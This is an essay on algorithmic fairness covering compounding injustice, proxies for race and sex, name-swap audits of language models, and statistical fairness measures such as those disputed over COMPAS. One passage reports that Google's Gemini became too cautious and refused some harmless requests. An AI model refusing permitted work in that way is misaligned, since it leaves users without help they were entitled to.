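Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that produces the facts recorded in accurate data. Improving the data can correct only the first. In one of her examples, a woman is more likely to die in the coming year because she has suffered domestic abuse, so a life insurer that prices policies accurately will charge her more.

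Hellman says that the insurer compounds the injustice because it adds to the harm Amy has suffered and takes the abuse as its reason for doing so. Both conditions matter. Someone who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery also adds to the harm of the robbery, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery is a reason for opening there.

Hellman thinks a decision-maker can also compound an injustice by acting on its immediate effects. In one of her examples, an employer does this by rejecting Aliyah, who lacks skills after attending a school that the state unjustly underfunded. Bank Loan has the same structure, with low income in place of low skills. The bank may still compound the injustice if it uses other information. Hellman imagines a lender that replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination at work could have affected all three, since low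 pay leads to missed payments, stress damages health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

The idea is older than machine learning. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, finds it in a 1969 case about a paper company whose seniority system kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The company had once reserved those jobs for white workers, so an accurate record of who had worked longest in them counted against the workers the company had excluded.

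Hellman argues that we have a reason not to compound an injustice, but that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a woman may leave a violent partner even if he is violent because someone abused him. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending, the principle may help only applicants who fall just short. Competition also limits the principle, since an insurer that charged all its customers a little more to cover victims of domestic violence would lose business to rivals. This is an argument for a law that binds every insurer, and 42 US states have banned at least some insurance discrimination against these victims.

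### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accuracy does not excuse the bank, but his objection is about future harm. Inequality does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers start to use the trait to guess at skills. People who expect rejection have less reason to acquire those skills, so the guess stays accurate. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, one person's failure to find work also leaves relatives and neighbours with fewer contacts and less money. If the group is already stigmatized, outsiders come to see its poverty as normal.

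An employer who could foresee exactly who would do a job best would still hire people from disadvantaged groups at lower rates, because disadvantage leaves people with fewer skills. Real predictions widen the gap, because strong candidates from a disadvantaged group tend to look less like past successes than other strong candidates do. An employer who picks the candidates who seem most likely to succeed will therefore choose even fewer of them.

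Eidelson's argument depends on whether changing a decision would improve matters, not on how the pattern arose. Suppose the invented bank lent to all 60 low earners in B instead of 18. Of the 42 extra borrowers, about 29 would repay and 13 would default. If a default costs a family more than about 2.3 times what it would gain from a successful loan, the new policy would leave the group worse off. Eidelson accepts that his argument would then favour the stricter policy, despite its larger racial gap.

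The two objections apply to different people. Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice, and who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. Her rejection compounds hardly any past wrong, but it still adds to the racial pattern. If a bank refuses a white man because he is poor, and he is poor because his employer stole his wages, the refusal compounds an injustice without adding to any racial pattern.

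Eidelson also doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release, and one prisoner scores badly because he was abused as a child. The state would want to use the test even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their situation. He suggests that Amy's insurer troubles us because it seems to accept the abuse as just another entry in its tables. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, similarly argues that the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from a different duty. Hellman replied to Eidelson that the two of them may simply have different intuitions.

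Bank Loan is more like the personality test than like Amy's case, because lenders would ask about income even in a perfectly just society. Eidelson's objection to the bank is therefore the more convincing of the two. But the objection gives a rejected applicant little to complain of on her own behalf, since the main reason to lend to her is that it would benefit society. Eidelson adds that we should avoid making people worse off if they are already badly off through no fault of their own, but this reason also applies to a poor applicant from A.

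### Whose theory of justice?

*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that campaigners may call the bank's model biased, and so demand that the bank change it, only if nobody could reasonably disagree with the demand. A disagreement is reasonable only if it would persist when both sides reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were adequately motivated by morality. The paper argues that several theories of justice still meet this standard. Egalitarians object to inequality itself, sufficientarians ask only that everyone have enough, and libertarians ask whether anyone used force or fraud. When reasonable theories conflict, the paper holds that the least demanding one should prevail, because imposing a stricter one would be authoritarian.

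The paper tests this on a program that detects a diabetic eye disease, with figures adapted from research in Singapore. Human graders catch 90 per cent of serious cases. The program catches 97 per cent in minority group M and 100 per cent in everyone else. Members of M are less likely to attend screening, partly because discrimination has pushed them into insecure work, and they make up only 73 of every 1,000 patients whom graders refer to specialists. The program would refer about 79 members and 1,030 others from the same population. More members would get treatment, but their share of referrals would fall from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent. A strict egalitarian would object to the program, but a sufficientarian might find nothing wrong with it. If it caught only 89 per cent of serious cases in M, all the main theories would give grounds for complaint, because those patients would get worse care than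 before.

The paper therefore allows an algorithm to be called biased only when three conditions hold. The algorithm must be less accurate for the group. Its use must violate even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice. And nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities. The bank's model does not meet the first condition, since it predicts repayment correctly for B.

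That first condition is hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples. The paper condemns the literacy tests that US officials once used to stop Black citizens from voting, and says a good account of bias should cover such cases. But a literacy test could measure reading equally well in Black and white citizens and still serve the officials' purpose if schools had taught Black children badly.

Calling the charge egalitarian also misidentifies what people disagree about in Bank Loan. Hellman's principle protects Amy because someone assaulted her, whatever one thinks of equality. The paper notes that some wealth in the United States goes back to slavery and to laws that kept Black people out of markets, so even libertarians may regard the resulting inequality as unjust. If B's poverty has a similar history, proponents of most theories can agree that it is unjust. They may still disagree about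 whether the bank or the government should remedy it.

The rule also restrains the people who complain about a loan refusal but not the bank that refuses them. Refusing a loan exercises power, even if, as a defender of the rule could argue, it makes no moral demand on anyone. Because the least demanding theory always wins under the rule, it will tend to protect people who benefit from present arrangements. The rule may fail its own test too. A regulator who told campaigners to stop saying "biased" until no one could reasonably object would be making a public moral demand, and many careful philosophers reject the idea that such demands need everyone's agreement. Benton's *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias* criticises Reuben Binns's proposal to deal with biased algorithms through public reason, and argues instead for an audit of the implicit moral assumptions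 of the societies that build and use these algorithms.

The objection is stronger against campaigners who treat any lending gap as proof that the bank has done wrong. They should explain to the bank why it is responsible for closing the gap.

### Judging a person by a true generalisation

A low earner in B who would have repaid has her own complaint. The bank refused her because other people with her income had defaulted.

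The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that decision-makers cannot avoid generalising. Even a bank manager who interviewed an applicant for an hour would have to rely on how people with similar habits had behaved. But Schauer thinks there can be good reason to ignore a generalisation that contains some truth. Eidelson quotes his description of sex discrimination law as "the mandated underuse of gender-based generalizations". People exaggerate such generalisations and apply them too often, so the law requires less use of them than the evidence would warrant. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of a dead person's estate. Schauer accepts that men may have had more experience of business at the time, but only because society had steered generations of women away from it. His argument is weaker against a well-tested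 model, whose predictions need not be exaggerated, but it still applies to a loan officer who reads too much into the model's score.

An accurate statistic can also mislead people about new cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far it holds for unobserved cases. Suppose 30 per cent of past borrowers in B defaulted, but lenders had charged them 25 per cent interest. Repaying $10,000 over three years at that rate costs about $398 a month. At 10 per cent it costs $323, and far fewer borrowers might default. A bank that offered cheaper loans but kept using the old default rate would be making a mistake, even though every record was correct. On Munton's account, this is a flaw in reasoning that can affect generalisations about ducks as easily as those about people.

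Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence supports it. She and other philosophers discuss the case of the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. If nearly all the other Black men at the club were staff, her guess that he was too was statistically sensible, yet she seems to owe him an apology. Basu thinks the woman owes it for what she believed as well as for what she said.

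Critics doubt that anyone can have a duty not to believe what the evidence supports. One answer is that a probability doesn't justify an outright belief about an individual, especially when a mistake would harm him. The woman could have thought "he probably works here" and asked a polite question. A lending model's estimate that an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying isn't a prediction that she will default, but the bank still has to approve or reject her. Such mistakes also tend to harm the same people repeatedly. If five institutions each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting someone, and their errors are independent, her chance of at least one wrongful rejection is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each time, it is 41 per cent.

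### Pictures of a job where most workers are men

A program that makes pictures or stories turns nobody down for a loan, but it raises the same question about accuracy. Suppose men hold 80 per cent of the posts in some job and appear in 97 per cent of the training images of it. Three image generators show men in 97, 80 and 50 per cent of their pictures of the job. The table gives each one's departure from three standards, in percentage points:

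| Men in the pictures | Compared with the training images (97%) | Compared with the workforce (80%) | Compared with equal portrayal (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0 | +17 | +47 |
| 80% | −17 | 0 | +30 |
| 50% | −47 | −30 | 0 |

Each generator is unbiased by one standard and biased by the other two. The 97 per cent figure is the hardest to defend, because users presumably want images that reflect the job rather than the habits of photographers. The other two figures suit different purposes. An article about who does the job today should show about 80 per cent men, since an even split could misinform readers. A careers leaflet for schools is about who could do the job, so an even split would not be misleading.

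The choice between 80 and 50 per cent does not follow from the choice between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal", because someone can believe that women are just as capable of the job and still want a picture of the present workforce. Eidelson's concern about patterned inequality does not imply a fixed number either. By that standard, the best share is whichever does most to weaken the stereotype, and only experiments on viewers could find that out.

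Each user sees only a few pictures. If someone asks for four, the generator that matches the workforce has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of showing only men. The chance is 89 per cent for the one that matches the training images and 6 per cent for the one that splits evenly. So even a generator with accurate proportions would often show only men to a girl who asked about the job.

A harmful portrayal of a group may be unfair even when its proportions are accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography. Scholars who call such results unfair hold that they would be unfair even if Black women were more likely than other women to work in pornography. People who search for a group are rarely looking for whatever most distinguishes it statistically from other groups.

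Some outputs are biased whether the goal is to match the workforce or to portray the sexes equally. The CVs that ChatGPT wrote for the 2025 study by Guilbeault and colleagues made women younger than men, although the workforce has no such gap. Checking only the share of women would miss this bias, because a generator could show the right number of women in a job and still make them look too young.

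## Ignoring group membership, and the problem of proxies

The simplest idea of impartial treatment is to ignore group membership when making a decision. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the view that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes.

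Removing the attribute from the data sometimes reduces bias. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes a text-processing program that was better at recognising statements by people who appeared often in its training text. When researchers masked names and pronouns during training, the program became fairer and performed as well as before. Removing gendered language from clinical notes also reduced gender bias in medical models without making them less accurate. In both cases, the attribute was expressed mostly in a few removable words.

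### A blind model in a divided city

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and lends to anyone with at least a 65 per cent chance of repaying. Twenty applicants from A and 80 from B live in a poor district where only 50 per cent of people repay, whatever their group. Everywhere else, 90 per cent repay. A model that learns these repayment rates will refuse everyone in the district, so it will approve 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, even though it has no data on group membership.

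Hiding the group still makes some difference. A model given the group but not the district would estimate an 82 per cent chance of repayment for everyone in A and 58 per cent for everyone in B, so it would approve all of A and none of B.

The bank could delete the district too. Every applicant would then have an estimated 70 per cent chance of repaying, and all 200 would get loans. Fifty more people would borrow and repay than before, but 50 more would default. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) argues that, in general, discouraging a program from relying on stand-ins for race or sex risks making its judgments less accurate, and that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

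In practice a bank has many more features, and deleting one leaves the others. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, where one feature is linked to a protected attribute, from complex ones, where several features together are. Suppose three features each indicate a person's true group 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority of the three will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of five such features about 94 per cent. A browsing history contains thousands of weak clues, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that it can reveal a person's gender.

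Ignoring group membership can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Suppose that among defendants with the same criminal record, 40 per cent of 800 men and 20 per cent of 200 women would reoffend. A model that ignores sex would estimate everyone's risk at 36 per cent. A court that detains people above 30 per cent would then detain all the women, even though their risk is 20 per cent. Danesi and colleagues therefore recommend training first on all the relevant variables, including sensitive ones. If the model used sex, however, a man could object that the court was detaining him partly because of his sex.

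### What makes a feature a proxy?

If the law forbids lenders to use race, it may also need to forbid proxies, which are features that stand in for race. But nearly everything about a person correlates slightly with race or sex, so the law needs to define which features count as proxies.

The most obvious definition of a proxy is a feature that correlates strongly with the protected attribute. The district in the bank example qualifies, with a correlation of 0.6 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The definition is harder to apply to a hiring algorithm, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that marks down graduates of five women's colleges. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 20 of the women attended one of these colleges. Attendance then identifies an applicant as a woman with certainty, but its correlation with being a woman is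 only 0.1, because 98 per cent of the women studied elsewhere. Anyone who defines proxies by correlation therefore has to decide whether a proxy must pick out only women or most women as well. Veteran status in *Feeney* raised the same difficulty, since almost all veterans were men but many men were not veterans.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose a narrower test, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Their example is a life insurer that may not use genetic information, but whose algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because members are more likely to have the genes. They point out that a firm can discriminate this way unwittingly, knowing only that a neutral-looking practice gives good results.

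The bank's district is not a proxy by this test, because living there lowers the chance of repayment within each group. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B repaid wherever they lived. People in the district would still repay less often, at 58 per cent against 82 per cent elsewhere, but only because most of them belong to B. The district would then be a proxy, although the bank would refuse the same people. Real postcodes are usually closer to the first case, since they also reflect wealth and income, so the test usually would not count them as proxies. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, treats this as a weakness of the test, because many people think of postcodes as the standard example of a proxy for race.

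The test works better for women's colleges. If their graduates succeed as engineers exactly as often as other women with the same training, the college adds no useful information beyond the applicant's sex. Veteran status barely fits the test, because Massachusetts used it to reward military service, not to predict who would work well. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* objects to a similar definition from the US Federal Reserve because it ties a proxy to one prediction task, so the same feature could be a proxy in one model and not in another. This makes it harder to draw up a fixed list of features to remove, but it is not obviously a mistake, because discrimination consists in using a feature for some purpose.

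Another view, which Hellman once proposed and then criticised, is that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. Postcodes qualify wherever housing discrimination helped to segregate a city. Veteran status qualifies because the armed forces kept women out of most positions. Attendance at a women's college arguably qualifies too, since many of these colleges opened when others refused to admit women.

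Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) also appeals to history, but is about what a feature represents. Its subtitle, "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", plays on the ordinary sense of "intentional", "on purpose", and a philosophical sense, being about something, as a map is about a place. On Johnson's view, a feature can be about race even if nobody chose it on purpose. In a notice of an earlier talk by Johnson, York University's news site YFile explains that she rejects both theories that require sophisticated intentions and theories that reduce proxies to statistics. She draws on the idea that what a thought represents depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. As a rough comparison, a photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it is a picture of whichever twin stood in front of the camera.

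For Johnson, whether a feature is a proxy depends on whether it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. She therefore denies that a proxy must correlate with the attribute today. Suppose officials in the 1940s cut off mortgages to a district because Black families lived there, and its houses fell into disrepair after decades without loans. The district is now as racially mixed as the rest of the city, but a model gives its residents lower scores because of the state of their houses. The district could still be a proxy for race on her account, although living there no longer reveals anything about a resident's race. A white resident might then have a complaint too, much as the shopkeeper in *CHEZ* did.

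Neither historical account covers the Facebook group. Hellman observes that people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them. Yet an insurer that used membership in the group would defeat the purpose of the law on genetic information. Hellman also questions Johnson's method of using cases that feel "morally dubious" to find out what a feature represents. The method may reveal only which features people think the law should restrict.

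Under US constitutional law, as *Feeney* illustrates, the test is instead whether someone chose the feature because of its link to the group. This test applies to a lender who is masking, but it identifies almost no proxies in machine learning. It can also apply to people who mean well. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting are unlawful if they function as proxies and are intended to advantage a protected group. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college, to admit more Black students, might fall under that guidance. Hellman and the legal scholar Sonja Starr argue that such policies are permissible.

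| A feature is a proxy if … | Postcode | Women's college | Veteran status in *Feeney* | Facebook group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with the attribute | yes, in a segregated city | in one direction only | in one direction only | depends how many friends and relatives join |
| it predicts only through the attribute | usually not | yes, if graduates do as well as other women | hard to apply | yes |
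| past injustice explains the correlation | often | arguably | yes | no |
| its use traces back to discrimination (Johnson) | often | arguably | probably | no |
| someone chose it for its link to the group | only if the lender is masking | only if the employer is masking | no, the Court held | no |

Hellman thinks that each account describes a real way of using the word, and that no further fact about proxies could show which is correct. She thinks people who ask whether a postcode is a proxy for race mostly want to know whether the law should treat decisions based on postcodes like decisions based on race. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why race is protected. She compares this to voting by proxy. If Sarah signs a form letting Paul vote for her at their club, he is her proxy because she chose him, regardless of how closely their opinions correlate. Hellman's view explains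 why statistics alone cannot give a bank's engineers a list of forbidden features, though it does not provide one either.

### Can sex or race be separated from its correlates?

All these accounts assume that a proxy is distinct from the protected attribute. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) challenge that assumption using a well-known case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments, because women more often applied to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants. For example, suppose one department admits 60 per cent of applicants and another admits 30 per cent, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the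 second, 54 men and 36 women will get in.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents the Berkeley case as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. One arrow runs from sex to admission, another from sex to choice of department, and a third from department to admission. To find the direct effect of sex, one imagines changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. This makes sense only if the arrows are modular, meaning that someone could change one without changing the others.

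Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this, and they compare it to religion. A researcher might draw "Catholic" as one box and "attends Sunday Mass" as another, with an arrow between them. If the boxes were modular, every Catholic could start attending Saturday services at a synagogue and Catholicism would stay the same. But Sunday Mass and the pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, even though one lapsed Catholic can skip Mass without changing the religion. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, not an effect of some inner trait called sex. Holding the department fixed therefore removes part of sex from the comparison.

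On this view, if living in the poor district is part of what belonging to B means in that city, a bank that refuses the district's residents acts on group membership itself, and calling the district a "proxy" understates what the bank does. The view is hard to apply without a way to tell which correlates are part of a group's social meaning and which merely accompany it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leave that question open. Without an answer, a bank could not tell whether income, credit history or taste in music is part of what belonging to B means.

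Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, answers an earlier version of Kohler-Hausmann's objection about race. He too doubts that anyone could change a person's race and nothing else. Had a rejected job applicant lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied for the job. But researchers can test for discrimination without imagining that life, by changing a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, and seeing whether the employer's response changes. Weinberger argues that race can be a social construction without being reducible to the signals people use to detect it.

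He does not claim that the test is free of moral and social assumptions. Whether a name, an accent or an address counts as a signal of race depends partly on how a society works and on what its members regard as discrimination. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, try to make such assumptions explicit. They treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level features and require a modeller to state which ones. The two sides partly agree, since *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* also accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they defend a theory of what race is and of what treatment is fair in light of it.

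### Changing only a name

In the best-known audit of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs with names associated with white or Black Americans. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more calls. On Weinberger's analysis, this is good evidence of racial discrimination if the names differ only in what they convey about race. If employers also infer the parents' education from a name, some of the gap might reflect class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would add that class may be part of what the employer perceives as race.

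The audit also leaves out what happened before the CV was written. In Weinberger's diagram, race affects hiring directly, through the employer's response, and indirectly, because earlier discrimination can deny people the chance to gain qualifications. Swapping the name on a CV measures only the direct effect. A bank that passed a name-swap test could still approve 80 per cent of applicants in group A and 20 per cent in group B because of where they live.

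In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran name-swap audits of language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the models whether to interview candidates whose names signalled different races and sexes. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias removed the gaps in interview rates between groups. The gaps returned, reaching up to 12 per cent, when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Wherever the models were biased, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found the opposite racial bias among employers.

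The models also inferred race from subtler clues, such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning gave no sign of this. Deleting names would therefore not have hidden candidates' race. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the models' internal activity, which represents each CV as a long list of numbers. They found a direction in those numbers that separated, for example, Black-sounding names from white-sounding ones, and moved every CV to the same middle point along it. If Black-sounding names averaged +2 and white-sounding names −2, every CV would be set to 0. The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 per cent, and always below 2.5 per cent.

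The edit is a more thorough form of unawareness, because it removes what the model has inferred as well as what the user typed. But the researchers had to use examples already sorted by race and sex to find the direction. If a group has lower incomes or fewer qualifications, the edit also cannot remove the resulting gap, even when the model cannot identify the group's members. And a test with names can miss bias that other signals reveal. The models in Törnberg's study rated Black names slightly higher but marked down African American English.

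### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers and for popes produced similar results. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the program to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases that clearly should not. The program had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

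When a user asks for a picture of "a footballer", varying the players' race is reasonable, because users come from many countries and the prompt doesn't specify a race. But the army of Nazi Germany served a regime built on racial persecution, so a picture that gives its soldiers the same racial mix as a modern football team misinforms people about who persecuted whom. Google's mistake was to apply one rule about groups to requests that called for different treatment.

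Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues built a test for such mistakes in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They argue that most fairness research assumes a model should treat all groups identically, although there is often good reason to distinguish between them. US law, for instance, requires men but not women to register for the military draft. Calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because the first insult repeats a common prejudice. A model that gave the same answer for both groups in each example would be wrong about the law and might misjudge the insult.

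The test contains about 16,000 questions in eight sets. Some are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, such as what a law says. Others are normative, with answers that depend on values, such as which remark is more harmful. Wang and colleagues separate both kinds from correlation tests, which measure whether a model associates a group with some trait. Each set mixes questions where the model should distinguish between groups with questions where it should not.

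This design allows two scores. Difference awareness measures how often the model draws the right distinction when a question calls for one. Contextual awareness measures how often the distinctions it draws are correct. Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction and 1,000 do not. A model that always answers "no difference" gets half the questions right, but its difference awareness is zero. A model that draws 800 correct distinctions and 800 needless ones scores 80 per cent for difference awareness but 50 per cent for contextual awareness.

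Among the ten models tested, all now old, the more capable ones did not reliably show greater difference awareness. Models that looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks did much worse on this one. Telling a model to avoid bias, a common remedy, often reduced its difference awareness, presumably because the instruction led it to treat everyone alike. The descriptive results are more secure because anyone can check facts such as who must register for the draft. The normative results depend on answers that people may reasonably dispute, so a low score could reflect different values from the researchers' rather than a failure to recognize a difference.

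### The data needed to find a bias

The bank in the divided city must know who belongs to which group to discover that it approves 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. If it guessed membership from the district, it would count everyone it approved as A and everyone it refused as B, and find a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 60. If it guessed from surnames, and the guesses were right 80 per cent of the time with errors unrelated to district, it would find approval rates of 68 per cent for A and 32 per cent for B, a gap of only 36 points.

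European data protection law makes it hard to use data on people's actual group membership. It generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive matters, with some exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

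In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a. It would also cover other AI systems and the organisations that use them, and would require processing to be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". The wider coverage would help an employer that buys a hiring program and wants to check it on its own applicants. The EU's institutions restored the stricter wording in their May 2026 agreement.

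The exception does not let a bank use ethnicity to decide who gets a loan. The bank could keep the group column in a separate file that only its auditors can open, so they can use it to check the lending model without making it available to the model. But the bank must eventually delete this data. If families move between districts or the bank retrains its model, the gap may return, and the auditors will have to show again that they need to know who belongs to B.

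## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

An auditor who knows which applicants belong to group B still has to choose a measure of fairness. She could compare the share of each group that got a loan, the share of each group's borrowers who repaid, or the share of each group's reliable applicants whom the bank refused. A model can produce equal results for the groups on one of these measures and very unequal results on another.

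### The main measures

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. Once the court knows what they did, it can sort the defendants in each group into four boxes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| Did not reoffend | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

Most statistical definitions of fairness require some quantity to be the same in every group. In the table, *N* is the number of people in the group and *s* is a score between 0 and 1.

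| Definition | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of the group that the tool flags | (TP + FP)/*N* |
| Equal positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged people who reoffend | TP/(TP + FP) |
| Equalized odds | false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) | FP/(FP + TN) and FN/(FN + TP) |
| Calibration | share of people with score *s* who reoffend | P(reoffends, given score *s*) = *s* |

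*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version of calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, but not that the score equal that rate.

Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal PPV. Suppose a court flags 100 people in each group, all with calibrated scores of 0.9 or 0.6. If 80 of those flagged in group A score 0.9, 84 of the 100 will reoffend. If only 20 of those flagged in group B score 0.9, 66 will reoffend.

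Demographic parity does not take into account what people go on to do. A bank could satisfy it by lending to the half of applicants from group A who are most likely to repay and to a randomly chosen half from group B. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives several examples in which equal rates hide outcomes that are blatantly unfair to individuals. A tool that never made a mistake would fail demographic parity if the groups had different base rates. As *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) points out, it would still satisfy equalized odds, because its error rates would be zero in every group.

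Individual fairness, as defined by Dwork and colleagues, limits the difference in a model's output for two people (*D*) to the distance between them (*d*). *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) writes this as *D* ≤ *d*. Suppose the output is an applicant's chance of getting a loan, and the bank counts an income gap of 10 thousand as a distance of 0.1. Two people who earn 39.9 and 40.1 thousand are 0.002 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. A bank that lends to everyone above 40 thousand and nobody below it breaks this rule. A bank that raises the chance of a loan gradually with income can follow the rule, but it must then decide some cases by lot.

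### The figures in the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The scores run from 1 to 10. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
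| Flagged and rearrested (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not flagged but rearrested (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged but not rearrested (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Neither (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because of its error rates. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. An earlier Northpointe study had compared pairs of defendants in which only one reoffended. The reoffender had the higher score 69 per cent of the time for white defendants and 67 per cent for Black defendants. ProPublica's own figures were lower but also nearly equal, at 62.5 and 62.3 per cent.

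The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness misdefines the false positive rate. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number the tool flagged, which gives 1 − PPV, instead of by the number who did not reoffend. That formula would give 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, which contradicts ProPublica's complaint that the rate was higher for Black defendants.

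Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff too low. But when ProPublica raised it to 8, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff.

An error in ProPublica's dataset weakened the evidence for Northpointe's side more than the evidence for ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The extra reoffenders distort the PPV but hardly affect the error rates. They add to TP and FN in roughly the same proportion, so the FNR barely changes, and the FPR does not count reoffenders. Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests can miss more offences in one group than in another.

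### Why equal PPV leads to unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates are a consequence of equal PPV when groups have different base rates. Let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people. Then *pN* of them reoffend, and the tool flags all but a share FNR of these:

TP = *pN*(1 − FNR).

Rearranging the definition of PPV gives the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

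The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend. Substituting the two formulas above gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) differs between them, so the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. The tool has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both groups.

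| | Reoffend | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Do not reoffend | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| Group B | 200 | 160 | 40 | 800 | 5% |

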